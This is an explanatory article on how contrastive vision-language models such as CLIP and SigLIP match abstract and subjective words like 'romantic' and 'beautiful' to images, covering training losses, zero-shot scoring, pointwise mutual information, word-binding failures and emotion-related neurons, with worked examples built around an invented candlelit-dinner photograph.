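# How vision-language models represent abstract and subjective concepts in images

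## Abstract words, subjective words and how a contrastive model matches them to images

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021) or Google's SigLIP (2023), has one encoder for images and one for text, and computes a score for how well a given image and text go together. A text-generating model takes an image as input and produces text. People use contrastive models to search photo collections, sort images into categories and filter training data for other models. The text doesn't have to name an object, so a user can get a score for "romantic" or "danger" as easily as for "candle". The meaning of the score is much less obvious when the word doesn't name something one could draw a box around in the image.

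In an invented photograph of a candlelit dinner, a couple sit facing each other across a small table with a white cloth. One lit candle and two wine glasses stand between them. The flame lights their faces from below, and the room behind them is almost black. The word "candle" names an object in this picture. "Romantic" also fits the picture but doesn't name any object in it. "Beautiful" fits for some viewers, but others will find the scene a cliché.

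### Abstract and subjective are different properties

An abstract concept, such as freedom or danger, has no single physical referent that one can see. A subjective concept depends on who is judging, so people looking at the same image give different answers. Computer vision research has often conflated the two. *Seeing the Intangible* (2023), a survey of image classification with abstract categories, found few explicit definitions, and the tasks it groups together include detecting emotion, beauty, personality and political affiliation. Party membership isn't visible in a portrait but can be looked up, while there is no record against which to check a judgment of beauty.

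Psycholinguists measure abstractness by asking people to rate words, without showing them pictures. In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) collected ratings for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions from over 4,000 participants. The scale runs from 1 (abstract, "language based") to 5 (concrete, "experience based"). The instructions explained that one can teach someone the word "couch" by pointing to a couch, but has to teach "justice" through other words because there is no simple way to demonstrate it. "Equality" has a mean rating of 1.41, "religion" 1.71, "chic" 2.26 and "lighter" 4.53. "Loving" got 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, which Brysbaert and colleagues found puzzling, since far more people have presumably experienced loving than sailing.

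The concreteness ratings are biased towards sight and touch. Raters were told to consider all the senses and their own actions, but mostly they didn't. Ratings rose with how strongly people see or touch the thing a word describes (correlations of 0.45 and 0.41) and fell somewhat with how strongly they hear it (−0.26), so "deafening" scored only 1.41. The bias towards sight matters less for studying pictures than for psychology, but a correlation of 0.45 is too weak to treat "concrete" as meaning "visible".

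Two other problems are more serious. Pollock (2017) showed in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* that for nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the mean does not reflect the judgements that participants made. A mean of 3, for instance, can come from raters who chose 1 and raters who chose 5. Löhr (2021) objected in *What Are Abstract Concepts* that most such studies rate word forms, which may carry several concepts. "Romantic", for example, can describe the mood of a dinner or a movement in nineteenth-century painting.

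One way to avoid the first problem is to use only words at the ends of the scale. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, chose 500 abstract nouns, rated between 1.07 and 1.96, and 500 concrete nouns, rated between 4.85 and 5.00. In a collection of user-tagged Flickr images, they could find 500 images for 463 of the concrete nouns but for only 151 of the abstract ones. Images for "accountability" could all suit the word while looking nothing like each other, whereas images for "allegiance" looked alike but conveyed little about allegiance.

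Rating a word in isolation cannot show whether it is subjective. Several people have to judge the same image, and the measure is rater agreement, or how far their judgements coincide. A concrete word can still be subjective. "Fat" has a concreteness of 4.52 and "hairy" 4.48 in Hugging Face's *concreteness ratings*, an online copy of the 2014 data. People can point to either quality, but each judge decides where it begins. "Religion" is among the most abstract words, but hardly anyone would dispute that it suits a photograph of a congregation at prayer. The standard deviations published with the ratings do not measure subjectivity either. The figure of 0.85 for "fat" reflects disagreement about how concrete the word is, not about which people are fat.

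"Romantic" and "beautiful" are both somewhat abstract and somewhat subjective. "Romantic" is the abstract example here because its main difficulty is that it lacks a referent, and "beautiful" is the subjective one because the main difficulty is that people don't agree on what it describes.

### From a photograph and a word to one number

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP with eight image encoders, of which five were ResNets, an older type of network, and three were vision transformers, which are easier to follow. A vision transformer first cuts the image into small squares, called patches. The strongest CLIP model of 2021 cut images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. In the dinner photograph, the flame might fill one or two patches and the dark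 room a few hundred.

The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds numbers that mark the patch's position, and passes all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's list using information from the others, so after a few layers the numbers at the candle's position also depend on the glasses and the faces. Finally, the encoder reduces the lists to a single list for the whole picture, called the image embedding.

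The text encoder converts text into a list of numbers, called the text embedding, which is the same length as the image embedding. It splits the text into fragments from a vocabulary of 49,152, runs them through its own transformer, and converts the output at the end-of-text marker into the embedding. The procedure is the same whether the text names an object, a mood or a judgment.

The model then scales both embeddings to length 1 and multiplies them entry by entry. If $x$ is the image embedding, $y$ the text embedding and $d$ the number of entries in each, the sum of the products is the cosine of the angle between them:

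$$\cos(x, y) = x \cdot y = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k y_k$$

This similarity score is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The loss that makes the scores meaningful

Both of CLIP's encoders start from random weights, so their first scores are meaningless. The scores improve through training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues collected pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search terms, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The search terms therefore include subjective words such as "romantic" and "beautiful" as well as concrete ones such as "candle".

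Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model computes the similarity score of every image in the batch with every text in it, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The loss, a number that training drives down, is in the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, lightly simplified:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

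Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ is the embedding of its paired text, both of length 1. The score of image $i$ with text $j$ is $x_i \cdot y_j$, where $j$ runs over the whole batch. The letter $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The model learns the positive scale $t$ along with its other parameters, and $t$ controls how much a small difference in scores counts. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100.

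Suppose image $i$ is the dinner and its text reads "Anniversary dinner at our favourite place". The first fraction compares the score of that text with the scores of all 32,768 texts for the same image. It approaches 1 when the true text scores far higher than the rest. The second fraction compares the score of the dinner image with the scores of all 32,768 images for the same text. If every score were equal, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4. Each training step adjusts the weights of both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower those of all other combinations.

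The procedure treats each of those other combinations as a mismatch, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If the batch contains a second photograph of a candlelit dinner, training pushes its caption away from the first photograph, even though the caption would suit both.

SigLIP, the model of Zhai and colleagues, replaces the comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each combination of image and text, so the loss for one combination does not depend on which other texts are in the batch. That loss is $-\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise. The learned offset $b$ starts at −10 because nearly all combinations are mismatches.

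Many text-generating models reuse an image encoder trained this way. For example, LLaVA and Molmo pass the output of a CLIP encoder through a connector into a language model, as Qu and Xie (2025) describe in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*.

### Scoring the dinner with three prompts

Once trained, a contrastive model can sort images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes one short text, or prompt, per category, and the model computes the similarity score of the image with each. A softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the $K$ prompts into shares that add up to 1:

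$$p_k = \frac{e^{t s_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{t s_l}}$$

This is the first fraction of the CLIP loss again, with the user's prompts in place of the other texts in the batch.

Suppose the three prompts are "a photo of a candle", "a romantic photo" and "a beautiful photo", with invented similarity scores of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23, and $t$ is 100. The exponents are then 27, 25 and 23. Only the gaps between them affect the result, so the prompts can be given weights of 1, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives "candle" 87 per cent and "romantic" 12 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with a different first prompt but the same photograph and other two prompts.

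| Prompt | Similarity score | Share, with "candle" | Share, with "bicycle" | Share, with "candlelit dinner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a candle | 0.27 | 86.7% | | |
| a photo of a bicycle | 0.15 | | under 0.01% | |
| a photo of a candlelit dinner for two | 0.31 | | | 99.7% |
| a romantic photo | 0.25 | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0.25% |
| a beautiful photo | 0.23 | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.03% |

The share for "romantic" runs from a quarter of one per cent to 88 per cent, although its similarity score is 0.25 in all three columns. A headline such as "the model is 88 per cent sure that this is romantic" would therefore reflect the choice of bicycles as an alternative. The shares also depend on the scale $t$. With $t$ at 10 instead of 100, the first set of prompts would give 40, 33 and 27 per cent. Making these three words compete is also odd, because the photograph can contain a candle and be both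 romantic and beautiful.

Using the raw similarity score instead only partly solves this. The score doesn't change when the other prompts do, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that an image is "a quarter romantic". CLIP's training also sets no threshold above which a word applies, because adding the same amount to every score in a batch would leave the loss unchanged. SigLIP's offset $b$ gives each score a fixed reference point, so users could in principle judge each prompt separately. However, they typically apply a softmax over the candidate categories to SigLIP as well, as *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains, points out. Since $b$ is the same for every prompt, it cancels in the softmax, and the result again depends on the other prompts.

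The wording of a prompt also affects how well the model matches it to images. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. One reason they give is a form of Löhr's ambiguity problem, since "crane" alone can mean a bird or a building machine. Adjectives such as "romantic" don't fit the "A photo of a {label}." template, so the user has to choose between something like "a romantic photo" and "a photo of a romantic dinner". The second prompt may score well simply because there is a dinner in the picture.

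### Localisation and conceptual association

When a model gives an image a high score for "candle" or "romantic", saying that it "sees" the thing in the picture can mean either localisation or conceptual association. Localisation is picking out the region of an image that a word refers to. For "candle", this can be checked by comparing an outline drawn by a person with the region that the model or some added method picks out. Conceptual association is a raised similarity score between an image and a word, whether or not the word refers to any region. The score for "romantic" is evidence of association, but it can't be tested for localisation because there is no correct region to compare with. Someone asked what makes the scene romantic may well point to the candle, but they would be giving a reason for using the word rather than identifying what it names.

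The CLIP and SigLIP losses use no information about location. Each image enters the formula as a single embedding $x_i$, without boxes, outlines or coordinates, so two encoders that produced the same embeddings by attending to different parts of the images would have the same loss. CLIP also trains on a random square crop of each image. If the crop cuts off the candle, "candlelit dinner" is still the right caption, and the model lowers its loss by matching the caption to whatever is left, such as warm light on two faces.

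The encoders can still carry information about place, since the patches come with positions and a model may match captions better if it encodes what is where. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) tested how well heatmaps, which colour an image by each region's computed contribution to a score, find objects in artworks with CLIP. It reported better results for larger objects and a separate influence from the stability of the concept. Developers can also train for location directly. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) changed the original SigLIP training recipe and reported significant improvements on localisation tasks. Such training can produce a better outline around the candle, but it does not supply a referent for "romantic".

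## What contrastive training teaches about a word that names nothing visible

In CLIP's training data, a caption containing "romantic" belongs to its image in the same way as a caption containing "candle", and training raises both scores. How high each should end up has an exact answer for an ideal model, meaning one that can give any score to any combination of image and text and that trains on unlimited data. The scaled score of such a model equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of image and caption, plus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For an image $I$ and a caption $C$,

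$$\mathrm{PMI}(I, C) = \log\frac{p(I, C)}{p(I)\,p(C)} = \log\frac{p(C \mid I)}{p(C)}$$

where $p(C)$ is the probability that an image picked at random comes with caption $C$, and $p(C \mid I)$ is the probability that image $I$ does.

### Why the ideal score is PMI

The core of the proof is older than CLIP. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) presented it for a loss they named InfoNCE, which they used to train separate models on speech, images and text. CLIP's loss is InfoNCE applied twice, once from image to text and once from text to image.

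The argument works like a guessing game. Take an image $I$, its true caption and $N-1$ captions picked at random from the collection, and shuffle the captions. If $C_i$ is the true one, it came from $p(C \mid I)$ and all the others came from $p(C)$. Comparing the probability of this case with that of the other $N-1$ cases, and cancelling what they share, gives

$$P(C_i \text{ is the true caption}) = \frac{p(C_i \mid I)/p(C_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(C_j \mid I)/p(C_j)}$$

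The first fraction in the CLIP loss has the same form, with $e^{t\,s(I, C_i)}$ in place of the ratio, where $s$ is the similarity score and $t$ the learned scale. The loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so $e^{t\,s}$ must be proportional to $p(C \mid I)/p(C)$. Taking logarithms gives $t\,s(I, C) = \mathrm{PMI}(I, C) + a(I)$. The term $a(I)$ can differ from image to image because adding the same amount to all of one image's scores doesn't change the fraction.

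The second fraction in the loss does the same comparison with one caption and $N$ images, and it requires $t\,s(I, C) = \mathrm{PMI}(I, C) + b(C)$. Both conditions hold only if $a(I)$ equals $b(C)$ for every image and every caption, so both must be the same constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result in this form for CLIP's two-way loss.

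*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) explains that SigLIP's yes-or-no loss also leads to PMI. A batch of $N$ pairs contains $N-1$ mismatches for every true pair, so the ideal SigLIP score satisfies $t\,s + b = \mathrm{PMI} - \log(N-1)$. With 32,768 pairs, $-\log(N-1)$ is −10.4, close to the starting value of −10 for the offset $b$.

The division by $p(C)$ comes from the mismatched pairs. A caption that is common in the collection often appears in these pairs, and each time training pushes its score down. When a batch contains two candlelit dinners, training also pushes down the score of each dinner's caption with the other's image. This is still useful because it teaches the model how common that kind of caption is.

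The derivation depends only on which captions are paired with which images, not on what the captions describe. A word for something invisible can therefore have a high PMI with an image if people use it with that kind of image and seldom elsewhere.

### "Romantic" scores higher than "table"

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 captioned images, of which 1,000 show candlelit dinners like the one in the example photograph. The counts below are invented.

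| Word | In all captions | In captions of candlelit dinners | Times chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candle | 5,000 (0.5%) | 400 (40%) | 80 | 4.4 |
| romantic | 2,000 (0.2%) | 100 (10%) | 50 | 3.9 |
| table | 20,000 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 3 | 1.1 |

"Romantic" has a much higher PMI than "table", and one not far below that of "candle", even though all 1,000 pictures show a table and none shows an object that "romantic" names. Frequency alone doesn't explain this. If "with" occurred in 100 of the dinner captions, as "romantic" does, but in 100,000 captions overall, its PMI would be 0.

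Putting an ideal model's scores for the three words through a softmax would give shares of 60, 38 and 2 per cent, in proportion to the "times chance" column. The probabilities of finding the words in a caption are 40, 10 and 6 per cent. To make the shares proportional to these probabilities, one has to add the logarithm of each word's overall frequency to its score before the softmax. The classifier that Uesaka and colleagues analyse includes such a term, but the usual zero-shot procedure omits it and so favours words that are rare in general and typical of the scene.

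The derivation is about complete captions, such as "Anniversary dinner at our favourite place", so applying it to a single word is a simplification. In an ideal model, the ratio for a word is the average ratio of all captions that contain it, weighted by how common each caption is. A user who types "romantic" instead gets the score for that word alone, which people seldom use as a full caption. The text encoder has to extrapolate from longer captions, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the result equals the average.

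### Why captions contain words for unseen things

Someone who posts a dinner photograph has little reason to write "table", because viewers can see it. A caption is more useful for what the picture leaves out, such as the occasion or how the evening felt. In "Anniversary dinner at our favourite place", "dinner" is the only content word that a stranger could have supplied from the picture. This account of people's motives is plausible but not based on measurement, and it describes a tendency at most, since a furniture shop will write "table" under a picture of a table. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) cites an earlier finding that objects appear in captions more often than attributes do.

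But a mood word can have high PMI even when most captions omit it. In the example, 90 per cent of the dinner captions don't include "romantic", but its PMI is high because the few that do cluster on a certain kind of picture. The collections are large enough for such clusters to show up. Qu and Xie counted 21,718 different words that each occur more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset built to resemble CLIP's unpublished one.

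### Where real models depart from PMI

No trained model reaches the ideal, which is fortunate in one respect. Suppose every image and every caption in a collection of 400 million pairs occurred only once. Literal counting would then give each true pair a PMI of 19.8, the logarithm of 400 million, and every other combination a PMI of minus infinity. A model that reproduced those values would have memorised the pairings and would be useless on a new photograph. The score for "romantic" is useful because the encoders give similar images similar embeddings, which pools the evidence across them, much as the table above pools 1,000 dinners.

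*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that similarity scores would have to reach minus infinity to represent PMI, so good embeddings presumably don't depend on learning it. This rules out exact PMI but not an approximation. With $t$ at 100, CLIP's scaled score can range from −100 to 100, and $e^{-100}$ is practically zero. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of mutual information, which is the average PMI over true pairs, and that a corrected loss that estimated it better did not improve self-supervised representations. PMI therefore explains what pushes the scores up and down, but one can't safely read its value off a trained model.

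The limited number of dimensions is another obstacle. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP represents each image and each caption with 512 numbers, and these have to reproduce a PMI value for every possible image-caption pair. Uesaka and colleagues give the example of "a photo of dogs", which suits many pictures, and "a photo of poodles", which suits a subset of them. They doubt that a single point per text can capture such relations, so they propose representing each image and text as a set of weighted points. They also show that if the scaled scores are never further than $\Delta$ from the ideal ones, the discrepancy adds at most $2\Delta$ to the loss of a classifier built on them.

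Batch size matters less than one might expect, since van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score doesn't depend on the number of mismatches. A larger batch does tighten the lower bound that the loss $\mathcal{L}$ gives on the mutual information $M$ of the image and text embeddings. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives this bound for CLIP as $M \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}$, where $N$ is the batch size. Because $\mathcal{L}$ can't fall below 0, a batch of 32,768 pairs can't guarantee that $M$ exceeds 10.4. A more serious limit for associations between words and images is that a random batch seldom contains the mismatches that would teach the model a fine distinction.

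The approximation is still good enough for some uses. Uchiyama and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to score each training image against the prompt "A photo of pets", then weighted the image by $e^{t\,s}$ while training a new CLIP model. Partway through training, the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising pet breeds than one trained without weights. To avoid numerical overflow, they had lowered $t$ from almost 100 to 10, which shrinks the ratios to roughly their tenth roots. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the ranking of images by score than for the exact ratios.

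### The gap between image and text embeddings

Even a caption that suits an image well typically gets a similarity score far below 1. LAION-400M, for example, kept image-text pairs with CLIP scores as low as 0.3. These low scores accompany the modality gap, in which image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. One explanation is that untrained encoders already place their outputs in separate narrow cones, and training never closes the distance. Another is that an image contains much more than its caption mentions, so the two can't fully align. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether the loss itself creates the gap. They trained two encoders on pairs of differently distorted views of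 the same handwritten digit. Both encoders processed images and started from identical weights, so neither initialization nor a difference between images and text could cause a gap. With the scale $t$ at 100, the value that CLIP reaches in training, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at first and separated as soon as training began. They propose that this happens because a model can lower its scores for mismatched pairs just by moving all of one encoder's outputs away from the other's.

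The loss alone can produce a gap, but the experiment that showed this used tiny networks and digits, so the other causes may still contribute in CLIP. Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with a loss that includes mismatches between two images or two texts. This loss narrowed the gap, did as well as the ordinary loss at finding the image for a caption and the caption for an image, and improved zero-shot classification on all four of their benchmarks.

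In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) broke down the embeddings of six models, including CLIP and SigLIP, into a large set of learned directions. They found that the directions active for only images or only texts accounted for the whole gap. Removing those directions closed the gap without harming performance, whereas most earlier attempts had made matching worse.

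A constant offset between image and text embeddings has little effect on the choice between "candle" and "romantic". Adding the same vector to every text embedding, before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1, changes all of an image's scores by the same amount. The offset does make it misleading to compare image-text scores with image-image scores.

### Associated words without binding

The PMI derivation determines scores only for captions that occur in the training data. "The grass is eating the horse" hardly ever appears as a caption, so it is hardly ever used as a mismatched caption either, and the loss does little to keep its score low. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. In its relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the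 horse is eating the grass" and the reversed version. In its attribution test, a model chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 63 per cent of relation cases and 62 per cent of attribution cases, where guessing would give 50.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this bag-of-words behaviour, because the model matches an unordered collection of words to the image. Standard tests had missed it. When the team shuffled the words within each caption in two common retrieval datasets, most models lost only a little accuracy at finding the right image, because those datasets seldom include two captions with the same words in a different order. The team argues that training batches seldom include such pairs either, so a model can reach a low loss without learning word order.

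In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 images by placing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, such as a lemon and an aubergine. They tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of one item by having it score a prompt with each of five colour words. CLIP was right 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed a single item. With two items, it was right 1.1 per cent of the time and chose the other item's colour 93.2 per cent of the time, for example labelling the lemon purple.

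If CLIP only added up the associations of separate words, yellow and purple should have tied, because both colours are in the picture. Yamada and colleagues suggest that "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow, so "purple" covers more of what remains, which is the aubergine. They call this concept association bias. To check this explanation, they repeated the test with items in unnatural colours, so that "lemon" no longer implied the lemon's colour. CLIP then named the right colour 43.6 per cent of the time and the other item's colour 51.7 per cent, close to the tie that simple addition predicts.

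The bias seems to come with contrastive training. OFA, a model trained only to generate output piece by piece, named the right colour in 85.5 per cent of the natural-colour cases and the other item's colour in 7.8 per cent. OFA differs from CLIP in more than its loss, though. Yamada and colleagues also added a transformer to process CLIP's image and text outputs together, and trained it on questions about images. Accuracy rose to 35.2 per cent with natural colours but fell to 21.6 per cent with unnatural ones. The transformer had apparently learned which colours things usually have, rather than which colour belonged to which item in the picture.

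In 2025, Koishigarina and colleagues showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain information about which colour belongs to which shape, but that this information is lost when CLIP compares them. They used computer-generated scenes with two coloured shapes and trained a linear classifier to read a given shape's colour from the embedding. It was right 96 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for texts, with chance at 12 per cent. CLIP's own similarity score picked the correct caption over one with swapped colours only 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Their modified version, LABCLIP, raised that to 95 per cent by multiplying the text embeddings by a single learned matrix, with both encoders unchanged.

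Both LABCLIP and NegCLIP, an earlier repair by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that retrains the encoders, learn from captions with swapped words, the mismatches that ordinary batches lack. Koishigarina and colleagues compared them on ARO's photographs, with these percentages of correct choices:

| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which attribute belongs to which object | 50 | 63 | 71 | 69 |
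| Who does what to whom, or what is where | 50 | 63 | 81 | 82 |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20 | 48 | 86 | 81 |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20 | 60 | 91 | 84 |

The gain is smallest for attributes, so the near-perfect result on coloured shapes doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs. LABCLIP also became slightly worse at recognising single objects.

These tests use mostly physical properties, such as colours and positions, so extending their results to moods is an inference. For "romantic", the lack of binding may do little harm, because the word describes the dinner as a whole and doesn't have to belong to the candle or the table. It would matter more if the man looked bored and the woman looked delighted, because a model that ignores word order could give "a bored man and a delighted woman" about the same score as "a delighted man and a bored woman".

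## Single neurons that respond to emotions, places and styles

Contrastive training raises the score for "romantic" on certain pictures, but the loss doesn't determine how the image encoder produces that score. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons to find part of the answer. They examined several CLIP models and focused on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet. The model pools this layer's output into the image embedding. Each neuron in the layer computes an activation at every position of a coarse grid over the image. If position is ignored, one can treat the neuron's activation as a single number that is high for some images and low for others.

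Some of these neurons respond strongly to a subject in any form. The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of the comic-book hero and a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues called such neurons multimodal and compared them to a neuron that neuroscientists described in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. CLIP's text encoder is not involved in these responses, because the written word is part of the picture.

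### Optimised images and dataset examples

One of the two main tools Goh and colleagues used was feature visualisation, which creates a synthetic image that activates a neuron very strongly. It starts from an arbitrary image, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. If a neuron responds to several kinds of thing, the image may be a nonsensical blend of them or show only one. To avoid this, they steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as text, logos or faces. With the face theme, the images for emotion neurons showed recognisable expressions such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock.

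The other tool, dataset examples, runs a large collection of images through the model and keeps those with the highest activations. These real pictures seem to make a network's responses easier to predict. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw images that strongly activated part of a network, then guessed which of two new photographs would also do so. They did better than chance after seeing optimised images, and better still after seeing natural ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects further published doubts, including that an optimised image may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour and that the neurons researchers pick by hand may be exceptions.

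Dataset examples show only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so for a few neurons, Goh and colleagues sampled images at many activation levels and sorted them by hand. Their East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but at moderate activation levels it seemed to respond mostly to ethnicity. Moderate activations are much more common than extreme ones, so the top images alone would have given a misleading idea of what this neuron usually responds to.

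### People, regions, emotions and styles

Goh and colleagues grouped the neurons into families. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. The Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and campaign slogans, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

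Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. On an unlabelled world map, they activate for the part that shows their region. By a fairly conservative estimate, about 4 per cent of the neurons in the layer were regional. All the models had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which seemed to fall under a Europe neuron instead.

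Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden. A neuron for "creative" responds to art studios, so a single neuron can associate a scene with a concept that no particular part of the scene depicts. Goh and colleagues caution that such neurons respond to cues people connect with an emotion, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels. Researchers have since also found emotion-related neurons in models that generate text. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), some of these neurons encoded the cause of an emotion, such as "killing", and others encoded the resulting emotion, such as "angry".

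Another family of neurons responded to art styles, meaning how someone drew, rendered or photographed an image. To estimate how many neurons have a clear subject, the team classified a sample of 50. They judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent mixed but with interpretable parts, and 6 per cent uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64 to 88 per cent. That figure also depends on the team's own judgement of what counts as interpretable.

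### Emotion words as sums of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than RN50x4 has emotion neurons, yet the model can match the rarer words to images too. Goh and colleagues explained this by combinations of neurons. If one ignores where things are in the image, the similarity score is approximately proportional to

$$v^\top W y = \sum_n v_n\,(W y)_n$$

where $v_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $y$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix that the trained model supplies. Each text thus gives every image neuron a weight, $(Wy)_n$, which can be positive or negative.

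The team took a list of emotion words from a psychological "feeling wheel" and put each into three prompts, one of them "i am feeling {emotion}". They computed the neuron weights for every prompt, then trained a sparse linear probe on them, a simple classifier that distinguishes the emotion words using only a few neurons per word. This gave a combination of neurons for each word. "Surprised" was celebration plus shock, "bored" was relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" was a soft smile plus hearts minus sickness. The team manually removed neurons that respond to fragments of text from these combinations.

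They also tested the top neuron in each recipe by feeding the model a blank image and artificially raising that neuron's activation. The score for the emotion word rose, which is good evidence that the neuron affects the score, although it doesn't confirm the rest of the recipe.

Suppose the recipe for "intimate" applied directly to the activations, with the invented weights below. The table compares the candlelit dinner with a picture of the same couple smiling just as warmly, but with one of them in a hospital bed.

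| Neuron | Weight | Activation, dinner | Contribution, dinner | Activation, hospital | Contribution, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft smile | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| heart | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| sick | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Sum | | | 1.7 | | 0.5 |

Many people would call the hospital scene the more intimate of the two. OpenAI made the same objection to the real recipe in its announcement of the study, calling the model's understanding of intimacy "reductive" because subtracting illness rules out intimate moments with loved ones who are sick.

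The probe may partly explain the negative weight on sickness in the recipe for "intimate". It selects neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others on a list, so sickness can get a negative weight just because other words on the list have more to do with illness. With a different list, the recipe might not include sickness. The objection still holds for the recipe, but one can't read the recipe as a full account of what CLIP associates with the word.

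Other recipes are more troubling. "Confident" drew on a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

### Missing, mixed and harmful neurons

Staff at OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. They searched for a "San Francisco" neuron but found none, and the city didn't break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspect the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in a more complicated pattern. So failing to find a "romantic" neuron would not show that the model lacks the concept.

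Other neurons each respond to several different subjects. One in CLIP responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues noticed that the subjects of such neurons often overlap superficially, for instance in spelling, though they couldn't rule out coincidence. The more general explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI models, attributes such neurons to superposition and to other constraints on how networks represent things.

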